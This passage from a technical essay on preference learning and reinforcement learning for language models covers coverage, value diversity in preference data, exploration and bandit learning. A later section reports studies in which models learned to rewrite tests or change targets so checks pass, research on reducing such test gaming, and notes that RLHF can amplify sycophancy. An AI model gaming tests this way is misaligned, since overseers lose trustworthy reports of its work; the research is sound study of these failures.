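Reinforcement learning against a reward model avoids this particular failure, because the model generates answers during training and the penalty applies to whatever it generates. If the reward model's scores lie between −*R* and *R*, a short argument limits the distance. The reference policy has distance zero, and the trained policy must do at least as well on the objective. The trained policy's average score can be at most 2*R* higher than the reference policy's, so

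$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 2R$$

The distance is therefore finite, and the trained policy never gives answer 3.

DPO and reinforcement learning need different amounts of coverage. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned scores on the reference policy's answers. For both methods, Song and colleagues bound the shortfall from the best policy by a constant times *C*√ε, where *C* is a version of the concentrability coefficient. For DPO, *C* must cover every possible policy, which makes it as large as one divided by the probability of the rarest answer. If that probability is one in a million and ε is 0.0001, *C*√ε is 10,000 and the guarantee is useless. For reinforcement learning, *C* only has to cover policies within a distance of 2*R*/λ from the reference policy. *C* can then be far smaller, though it can still be very large when the permitted distance is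 large.

These results show that errors and gaps in the data affect the two methods differently. They don't contradict *Distortion of AI Alignment*, which compares ideal solutions.

Song and colleagues also tested a remedy, HyPO, which trains on the same comparisons as DPO but measures the model's distance from the reference policy on answers it generates during training. These extra answers need no labels. On a standard summarisation task, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO. The distance from the reference policy was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. Reinforcement learning still achieved higher win rates.

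Staying close to the reference policy has the same drawback as pessimism. If answer 3 is the religious reply that some grieving users want, a model trained by reinforcement learning will reliably fail to give it. Exploration bonuses are one attempt to address this problem.

A model can sometimes infer the missing preference from similar answers. In an example from Song and colleagues, answer 2's features lie halfway between those of answers 1 and 3, and the model starts by giving each answer a third of the time. If it learns from comparisons to give answer 2 about 2.7 times as often as answer 1, it must also give answer 3 about 2.7 times as often as answer 2. The probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. Answer 2 is now less common than at the start, although it won the comparisons, and the most common answer is one that nobody compared. As with action C's predicted reward of 0.85, the data don't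 show whether people actually prefer answer 3 to answer 2.

### How narrow are the answers in practice?

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how far current models' answers fall short of the range people want. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

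The survey covered 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and showed each person 20 of them. Each prompt came with four answers from Meta's model Llama 3.3, one of which was the model's default answer. The researchers chose the other three so that two expressed opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced. For 70% of the prompts, that dimension was one of Inglehart and Welzel's two.

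A person's score on each dimension was the average of the answers they chose, with secular or self-expressive answers counted as 1, balanced answers as 0.5, and traditional or survival-oriented answers as 0. The average person scored near the middle, but all five countries had substantial numbers of people in every quadrant. Scores varied mostly within countries, and the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries, possibly because the prompts were about daily life rather than politics.

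The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more or less secular or self-expressive than the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores were in the secular, self-expressive quadrant. Scores in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but were somewhat more spread out. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

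The models' English scores matched 41% of the human scores. To calculate this, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at or above both. This measure is fairly generous because it includes people who are more secular or self-expressive than any model. The result is broadly in line with surveys of general values. *EVALUESTEER* sorted about 94,000 World Values Survey respondents on the same two dimensions and placed 29% in the secular, self-expressive quadrant and 41% in the opposite one.

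The 41% figure doesn't mean that the other 59% dislike what models write. In the main analysis, Zhang and colleagues left out every choice of the default Llama answer, because it usually gave people a second secular or self-expressive option. People chose it often:

| Country | Choices that went to the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
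| India | 35% |

In every country, people chose the default answer more often than the 25% expected from picking among the four at random. They may have liked its values or found it better written than the three answers produced to specification. Including these choices shifted human scores towards self-expression, but a significant share of people in each country still leaned towards survival values, and the traditional–secular scores remained balanced. The survey is therefore good evidence that people differ when they have a range of values to choose from, but weaker evidence that they are unhappy with the default answers.

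### Asking one model for four different answers

To build a typical preference dataset, developers draw several answers independently from a model, often at a high temperature, which makes its word choice more random. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged over the models, 15% of sets of four such answers contained at least one expressing traditional values, and 30% contained at least one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase these shares, since a model can word the same outlook in many ways.

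They therefore tried negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of that kind less likely. A single prompt was enough to do this. It began, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", and did not name any values. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%.

Independent sampling can be inefficient, as a rough calculation shows. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, 15% coverage in sets of four would imply a chance of about 4% per answer. Reaching 60% coverage would then take about 23 answers per prompt, far more than most people would want to compare. The models could write traditional answers but rarely did unless someone asked for variety.

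The next experiment tested whether the wider range affected training. It used prompts from PRISM, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. PRISM contains conversations that 1,500 people had with 21 models, often about values. The researchers compared three sets of candidate answers to the same prompts: answers sampled independently from Llama 3.3, the original PRISM answers sampled independently from the 21 models, and answers Llama 3.3 wrote when instructed to be diverse.

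In each set, a GPT-4o judge picked the answer that best expressed a target value, as a person with that value might. The researchers used four methods to move two Llama models towards each of the four values. Prompting showed the model ten examples of preferred answers. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate the preferred answers. DPO trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded answers that the judge ranked above an answer from the dataset.

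The judge finally compared the trained models' answers with the original models' answers to 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means that training had no net effect. These are averages over the four values and the two models:

| Method | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, asked for diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% |
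| DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

Using 21 models instead of one made little difference, because the models tended to express the same values. Asking one model for varied answers gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of method, value and model. The exception was prompting the smaller model towards survival values, where the original PRISM answers did better and neither dataset had the intended effect.

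Diverse answers even helped the models learn secular values, which already dominated the ordinary answers. With DPO, the smaller model's win rate for secular values was 53% on independent answers and 70% on diverse ones. This makes sense because a model can learn about a value from a comparison only if the two answers differ on it. When all four answers are equally secular, the judge's choice among them is arbitrary.

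The GRPO results may be confounded by the penalty for leaving the reference policy, which the researchers adjusted in each setting. It was often weaker with the diverse answers, which let those models change more. With a weak penalty, some models trained on independent answers had collapsed into refusing requests or replying "no" to almost everything. But for traditional values, the penalty was the same for Llama's independent and diverse answers. Diverse answers still raised the smaller model's win rate from 51% to 83% and the larger model's from 62% to 79%, so differences in the penalty can't explain the whole effect.

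The labelling rule never changed. Someone training a model towards traditional values could have rewarded exactly the right answers and still had almost no effect, because the candidates were too alike. A curator could therefore prevent a model from acquiring certain values by keeping the candidate answers uniform. The experiment doesn't show that varied answers would instil any particular value, since the judge's labels determined which values were rewarded. It also doesn't show a lasting change of values, because the test prompts were of the same kind as the training prompts and the researchers measured only what the models wrote.

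### Who decides what counts as varied

The results depend on the judgements of a language model, GPT-4o. In the survey part of the study, GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' on 80% to 91% of answers, depending on the language and the dimension. On 120 hand-labelled PRISM comparisons, its accuracy was 86% for traditional versus secular values and 78% for survival versus self-expression. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and scored the trained models, so even if its standard for traditional values is slightly wrong, the test still shows whether a model could learn that standard from the candidate answers.

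The study covers only two value dimensions, which weakens some of its conclusions more than others. If ordinary datasets can't teach a model even these broad differences, that is already a serious shortcoming. But two dimensions provide much weaker support for the claim that negatively correlated sampling helps models learn human preferences in general, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

Negatively correlated sampling also doesn't remove the curator's influence. The curator chose to ask for diverse values instead of, say, diverse political views or levels of caution. Which values appear then depends on the language model. When the prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", the answers differed mainly in whether they encouraged the user to take a break or get back to work. Even with the instruction to diversify values, 40% of the sets contained no traditional answer. Chen and colleagues'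 formula can't directly predict how this sampling affects the trained policy, because it assumes that the answers in a pair are drawn independently.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default. At least ten people compared the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM has one person per prompt. With several people judging the same answers, researchers can look for disagreements like the one among the 100 people above.

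A language model wrote the dataset's ready-made prompts under instructions to avoid politics, human rights and mental health, among other subjects. Participants could also write their own prompts, and their instructions suggested politics and religion as possible topics. The data therefore include preferences about the excluded subjects mainly where participants chose to ask about them.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, object that PRISM and Community Alignment mostly record preferences between generic chatbot answers, without isolating the values behind them. They also note that more than 40% of PRISM's participants came from the United States and Britain. They started instead from an international values survey, and used language models to turn the responses of 2,000 people in 20 countries into everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma has one answer that fits the person's views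 and one that doesn't, which gave about 500,000 pairs of answers.

Agarwal and colleagues trained separate models for five countries on these pairs. The models' answers matched the target country's profile in an independent study of national cultures more closely than those of models trained on Community Alignment or models only told the user's country. The method guarantees that the two answers in a pair differ on a value, whereas independently sampled answers rarely do. It also leaves more decisions to the curator. For example, the researchers kept only the 41 of the survey's 59 groups of questions that they judged to be about what people ought to do. The survey's respondents never saw the answers in the pairs, so the preferences in PLURAL depend partly on how three language models translated survey responses into advice.

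## Behaviour a language model rarely or never tries

Every pair in PLURAL contained two opposed answers by design. Reinforcement learning usually doesn't guarantee this because the model writes its own answers. The model can only be rewarded for answers it has written, so a reward can't strengthen any others.

Suppose only one answer to a prompt earns a reward of 1, and the model gives that answer with probability *p*. The average reward is then *p*. Policy-gradient methods raise an answer's internal score θ in proportion to how much this increases the average reward. Since *p* = *e*^θ/(*e*^θ + *c*), where *c* is the total weight of the other answers, that proportion is

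$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p)$$

At 50% this comes to 0.25. At 0.5% it is about fifty times smaller, and at zero there is no push at all.

Real training is more abrupt because it works from samples. GRPO, for example, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If every answer in the group gets zero, the model learns nothing from that prompt. When each answer has a 0.5% chance of earning a reward, this happens to 96% of groups of eight.

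More patience would not entirely solve the problem. In the ideal result that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives for this kind of training, the reward takes the place of the win rate in IPO's formula:

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

If β is 5, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 148. An answer that starts with a probability of 0.5% ends at 43%, one that starts at one in a million ends at 0.015%, and one that starts at zero stays at zero. The same formula applies to traits that many answers share, such as flattery. If flattery is more common among high-reward answers than among the model's answers overall, stronger training makes it more common.

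In neural networks, though, strengthening one answer can also strengthen similar ones that were never rewarded. How far this goes is part of a dispute about what reinforcement learning can add to a model.

### The coverage profile

An answer with a probability of 0.5% has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) and a 99.3% chance in 1,000. Whether such an answer is "available" therefore depends on how many draws the developer can make.

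In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a measure. Let π be a policy that gives good answers and π̂ the model. For any number *N* of at least 1, the coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the chance that an answer drawn from the good policy is at least *N* times less likely under the model than under that policy. A low number means good coverage, despite the name.

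Take ten equally common prompts, each with a single good answer that π always gives:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the model gives the good answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |

The profile is 40% at *N* = 100, because four prompts have ratios above 100, and 10% at *N* = 1,000. The one missing answer would make the concentrability coefficient infinite, whereas the profile shows how much is missing at each budget.

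Chen and colleagues prove that the profile determines, up to constant factors, how well a model does when someone draws about *N* answers and keeps the best. In the example, 100 draws per prompt miss the good answer 28% of the time, and 1,000 draws miss it 10%. The link to reinforcement learning is less settled, though they note that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary there too.

The usual measure of pretraining, how well a model predicts the next token on average, can miss these differences. On a task about paths through graphs, this measure kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Chen and colleagues also prove that next-token prediction tends to give good coverage of whatever the training text covers. They think good coverage is unlikely for tasks that the text leaves out. Whoever chooses the pretraining text therefore already has some influence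 over what reinforcement learning can find later.

### Raising and suppressing one sentence

Correlations between coverage and later success could have many causes. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed the starting probability directly. They wanted four models from Alibaba's Qwen family to produce a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates.

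Before reinforcement learning, the researchers made two altered copies of each model. They trained one on film lines, 20% of which were the target quotation, and the other to make the quotation as unlikely as possible. All versions then went through reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward. The exact quotation earned the reward, minus a deduction for any extra text, and anything else earned nothing. The table shows how often each version produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before and after reinforcement learning.

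| Model | Raised | Unaltered | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

The unaltered Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly. Qwen3-8B is the largest of the four, but it learned nothing without help because it never produced the quotation. Its failure to do so in 10,000 samples doesn't prove that the probability is exactly zero, but the probability was low enough that no attempt during training earned a reward.

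This evidence is unusually clean because the copies of the model differ only in their extra training and all receive the same reward. However, the task is artificial. Few people care about a single exact string, and most useful behaviours have many acceptable forms.

### Credit for partial success

Clay and colleagues next gave partial credit for answers close to the target. For the quotation, the reward was higher the fewer single-character edits were needed to turn the answer into the target. Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7%. The unaltered Qwen3-8B and all the suppressed models stayed at zero. Partial credit can also weaken the incentive to get everything right. The quotation has 68 characters, so an answer with seven wrong ones still gets a reward of about 0.9. The raised copy of Qwen3-1.7B did worse with partial credit than without it.

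They also tried a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0, and the answer is 117. A language model acted as judge and gave increasing amounts of credit for five steps of the solution, with deductions for going round in circles. These are the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over 128 attempts:

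| Training reward | Raised | Unaltered | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| All-or-nothing | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

A rough calculation shows why partial credit can make so much difference. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the whole solution in 0.24% of attempts, so only 2% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. But 94% of groups contain at least one attempt with the first step right. Rewarding that step makes it more reliable, which makes the next step easier to reach, and so on until complete solutions become common.

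With partial credit, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, although it never gave the right answer. An attempt earns 0.6 if it completes all five steps without stating the correct result, or if it answers 118. The model may therefore have learned nearly all of the solution while still avoiding the number that earlier training had suppressed.

Partial credit changes the reward, so this example involves more than curation. It also requires someone to know what progress towards the goal looks like, which was possible for one equation with a known solution but would be much harder for a quality like honesty.

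### Random rewards and the choice of prompts

If training mostly strengthens what a model already does, even a meaningless reward might appear to help. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that training with random rewards improved the mathematics scores of Qwen models. These models generated their own answers, so a fixed dataset, which made wrong rewards harmless in offline learning, can't explain the result.

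Clay and colleagues tested whether the choice of prompts was responsible. They trained models with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, using either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 prompts on many subjects. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on two mathematics benchmarks when trained on the mathematics prompts. When trained on the broad prompts, it barely improved on one and got worse on the other.

The same test harmed OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, but which abilities declined depended on the prompts. After about 400 steps on the broad prompts, its scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed. On the 100 mathematics prompts, its school mathematics score fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge fell only from 65% to 62% and instruction following from 79% to 77%.

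Changing only the prompts determined whether the same random reward improved a model's performance in mathematics, damaged it, or damaged performance in almost everything. Clay and colleagues suggest that a random reward more often falls on answers the model already favours, which reinforces them when the same few prompts keep returning. Qwen's favoured answers in mathematics were often right, so reinforcing them helped. This explanation seems incomplete, because common answers also receive more of the low rewards. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of prompts from that of their variety.

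### Does training add behaviour or only amplify it?

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Trained models did better when *k* was small, but the original models often caught up when *k* was large.

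Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern for Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that generates text with the original model but takes the next token from the trained model whenever their top choices differ, which happens at about 4% of tokens.

| Attempts per problem | Original | Trained | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
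| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the original disappears when both models get 256 attempts. Much of its advantage on the first attempt comes from small changes. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain in first-attempt accuracy. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, made accuracy much worse.

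The hybrid complicates the argument for pure amplification. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved more of them than the trained model did, so the trained model's choices have some value that its own pass@k doesn't show. The hybrid's lead over the original model was less certain, and Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that training created new ways of reasoning.

A smaller test also supports amplification. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model, always choosing its most likely next token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each problem at least once in 64 random attempts. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but much of the improvement came from better formatting of answers.

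Clay and colleagues' partial-credit result is weaker evidence than they suggest against the view that training can only select from what a model already does. The unaltered model already solved the AIME problem 3.9% of the time, so it had about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. By the pass@k standard, partial credit therefore amplified an existing success, though much more effectively than all-or-nothing reward did. The models that never produced the target did not learn to produce it. In support of their view, Clay and colleagues also found that the trained model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one they had taught the raised copy.

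Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, gives a better test of whether training can add something. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave several copies of a model different lessons, then applied the same all-or-nothing reinforcement learning to each. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems:

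| Lessons before reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The model could perform each operation perfectly but never combined them successfully, so it never earned a reward. After 100 examples combining the two, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 18% to 48%. Merely amplifying solutions that the model could already find in 64 attempts would not raise this share.

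Google's Gemma 3 seemed to be an exception. After separate lessons in F and G, it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, its success rate with a single attempt per problem was 47.6%. However, training records showed that before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to learn a method that worked on other prompts.

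Qu therefore argues that the answer depends on the starting model. If the model already produces complete solutions, training makes them more common. If it has the necessary skills but rarely combines them, training can teach it to do so, provided that it sometimes succeeds. If it lacks a skill, it may need examples first. These experiments used small models and an artificial task, but they explain how both sides of the dispute can have sound results. Qu also warns that pass@k can overstate a model's ability when answers are easy to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of the original models' successes after many attempts may be lucky guesses.

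### Exploring on purpose

Developers can also reward a model for trying something different. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, first show why this may be necessary. They consider online DPO, which repeatedly samples answers from the current model, has people compare them, and trains on the results. Even with one prompt and two answers, there is a reference policy for which this method has a constant chance of staying well short of the best policy for

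$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\lambda)}$$

rounds, where λ is the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. If λ is 0.01, that comes to about 134,000 rounds. The reference policy gives the better answer so rarely that nobody gets to compare it.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\text{DPO loss} + \alpha\sum_i \ln \pi(\tilde y_i)$$

Here the answers ỹ come from the reference policy and α sets the strength of exploration. Training minimises the total, so the extra term pushes probability away from familiar answers. In the earlier example, where nobody had compared answer 3, DPO favoured neither a policy that includes it nor one that leaves it out, whereas XPO favours the one that includes it. The model then writes answer 3 often enough for people to judge it, and if they dislike it, later training makes it rare again.

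The extra term amounts to optimism about what the model hasn't tried. In DPO, every policy corresponds to a set of reward scores through

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-V)/\lambda}$$

where *V* is the best result that those scores allow, after the penalty. Lowering π(ỹ) means making *V* larger compared with the familiar answer's score. The policy behaves as if something better than the familiar answers exists, which is the opposite of what a pessimistic offline learner does.

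Xie and colleagues prove that XPO needs a reasonable number of comparisons even when the starting model has poor coverage, under certain conditions on the problem. In a preliminary experiment, it matched other versions of DPO with significantly fewer comparisons. A low number of comparisons does not make the search cheap, though. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study algorithms that get their candidate answers by sampling from language models. They prove that in the worst case, the number of samples must be at least on the order of

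$$\min\left\{\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\;\; e^{R/\lambda}\right\}$$

where π\* is the best policy and *R* the largest possible reward. If the best policy gives an answer half the time and the starting model gives it once in a billion attempts, the first quantity is 500 million. Clever exploration can spare people from judging all those samples, but the computer still has to produce them unless the penalty is strong enough to make the second quantity small.

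Another approach uses the language model's own internal activity to decide which answers are different. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, average the network's final hidden states over an answer to get a list of numbers *h*. Within a group of answers to the same prompt, the bonus for an answer is

$$h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^{\top}$$

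with λ now a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If three answers in a group have *h* = (1, 0) and one has *h* = (0, 1), the first three get a bonus of about 1/3 each and the unusual one gets about 1. Rewording an answer earns little unless the change also shows up in the hidden states.

Tuyls and colleagues added this bonus to GRPO and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics. The resulting model solved as many AIME problems in 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model did in 256. It also avoided the usual loss of accuracy when many attempts are allowed. Ordinary GRPO moved the model towards answers that were already likely under the original model, while training with the bonus moved it towards less likely ones.

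Unusual answers can still be bad ones. In a separate test, Tuyls and colleagues used the bonus to select varied answers from a large pool. This helped strong models most and sometimes hurt weak ones, perhaps because weak models' hidden states are less informative. It also failed when a high temperature had filled the pool with less coherent text, which can look novel without being correct.

Exploration can also mean choosing which answers people compare. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a Gemma model write 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks predicted which answer in each pair a person would prefer, and the algorithm requested feedback on the pair for which their predictions varied most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."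 The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary offline training with 200,000. Some of the gain came from updating the model continuously on new answers, since a version that chose pairs at random also beat offline training. The researchers extrapolate a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million comparisons. A reward model simulated the human raters by giving each answer a single Bradley–Terry score, so the experiment did not include the kind of disagreement between raters that can make the winner depend on which comparisons are chosen.

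This method can only select from answers the model would write anyway, because it doesn't prompt the model for variety as negatively correlated sampling does. An answer with a 0.5% probability has a 7.7% chance of appearing among 16 candidates, and one with zero probability never appears.

### From capabilities to values

These experiments measure capabilities, such as solving a problem or reproducing a sentence, or the general quality of answers. They don't show that exploration changes what a model consistently favours. Values may differ from capabilities because a model may need considerable luck to solve a hard problem, but it can usually write a flattering or dishonest answer when asked. For such behaviour, the question is how often the model tries it without being asked.

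*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an experiment on values because it varies how often models see examples of cheating. In each task, the model must reach a target number with a calculation that uses every given number once. It submits one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, and the reward depends only on whether the test passes. The model can therefore get the same reward by solving the problem honestly or by changing the target or the test.

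When researchers put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. They then trained models on 15,599 sample solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. The models still almost never cheated after this training, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to cheat on most problems, and both had cheating rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, so the effect of a few examples varies by model.

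The sample solutions changed the models in other ways besides exposing them to cheating. To isolate the effect of exposure, Khalifa and colleagues made three datasets of 2,000 solutions with cheating rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and gave three smaller models the same amount of training on each. Cheating took longest to emerge with the 5% dataset. Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time whichever dataset it had seen. Two Qwen models settled at about 19% and 40% with the 5% dataset, compared with 45% to 52% with the others. This comparison shows only the effect of adding more examples of cheating, because all three datasets already contained some.

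The data also seem to have affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the examples, almost always rewrote the test so it would pass. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without them, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. These are different models, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

This is the closest match here to the claim that data can determine values while the reward stays the same. Honesty and cheating received equal reward, and earlier examples influenced which became more common. The learned behaviour also appeared on ordinary programming benchmarks that the models had not trained on, which is some evidence of a lasting disposition. But an ordinary test could easily have revealed the cheating by the end of training. The result also depended on cheating being rewarded, because reinforcement learning would not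 have favoured the cheating examples if the models had been unable to access the test file.

Reducing how often a model tries a bad behaviour may keep training from reinforcing it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tests a regularisation method called PPR during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. One model trained without PPR gamed the tests in 49.8% of its answers under a system prompt that matched its training. Adding PPR sharply reduced the cheating and preserved the gains in accuracy. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that PPR discourages cheating early, so reinforcement learning has fewer chances to sample and reward it.

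Developers can also train a model in situations where it tends to go wrong. *MiRL* (2026) starts reinforcement learning from records of an agent working at a computer's command line and about to repeat a known misbehaviour. In new situations of the same kind, trained agents repeated four such misbehaviours less often, according to two different judges. The method also raised success over many attempts more than standard reinforcement learning did. The developers change where the agent starts, and the agent discovers for itself which alternatives earn a reward.

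## Learners whose own choices produce their data

In the tandem study, a network that learned from another network's play did better once part of the data came from its own play. A learner that collects its own data tends to correct its overestimates, because it tries the actions it overrates and sees the results. Its underestimates usually persist, because it avoids those actions and so gets no data showing that they are good.

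Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between a safe option, which always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one, which gives +2 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6. The risky option is better, with an average reward of 0.2. The learner tries it once and keeps choosing it only while the average reward it has observed from it is above zero. Otherwise it switches to the safe option and never returns, because choosing the safe option gives it no new information about the risky one.

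The average is above zero exactly when the total is. Let *q* be the probability that the total, if the learner kept going, would ever fall one point below its current level. Either the next trial loses a point, or it wins two and the total must then fall by three, one point at a time:

$$q = 0.6 + 0.4\,q^3$$

Both 1 and (√7 − 1)/2, or about 0.823, solve this equation. The smaller root is the right one because the total tends to rise, so it may never come back down. The learner quits at once with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4 it has a total of 2 after the first trial, and it quits later if the total falls by two points:

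$$0.6 + 0.4\,q^2 \approx 0.87$$

So 87% of such learners permanently avoid the better option. The opposite mistake, preferring a worse option, can't last. If the risky option won only 30% of the time, it would be worth −0.1 on average. A learner with a lucky start would keep trying it until the average of its own results dropped to zero, which is certain to happen eventually.

### Incomplete learning and the hot stove effect

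This learner is short-sighted because it ignores what it could learn from another trial. But a learner that considers this can also stop too soon. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, compared a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product to a gambler at a slot machine with two arms, where each arm is a price. He showed that even a seller who follows the best possible plan may never learn the true demand.

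Experiments cost money now and pay off later. Suppose a seller can run a test that costs 1 today and has a 5% chance of revealing a price that earns 1 more on every later day. If each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, the test is worth 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, and the seller is right to skip it. If each day counts for 0.99 times as much, the test is worth 4.95, and the seller is right to run it. Francetich and Kreps note in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (2023) that whenever future rewards count for less and the options are independent, even an optimal learner has some chance of settling on a worse option for good. Easley and Kiefer proved in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988) that, in a much broader class of problems, a learner's beliefs converge, though not always to the truth.

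A learner can also get stuck without bad luck. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In one example, the chance of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, the chance of a sale is 50% under both curves. A seller who thinks the second curve is twice as likely as the first, and who wants the most revenue from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. Neither a sale nor a refusal at that price is evidence for either curve, so the seller's beliefs never change. The seller earns an average of 0.50 per customer, while the best price would earn 0.54 under the first curve or 0.53 under the second. The paper also shows that sellers with other initial beliefs can drift towards the same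 price and stop learning.

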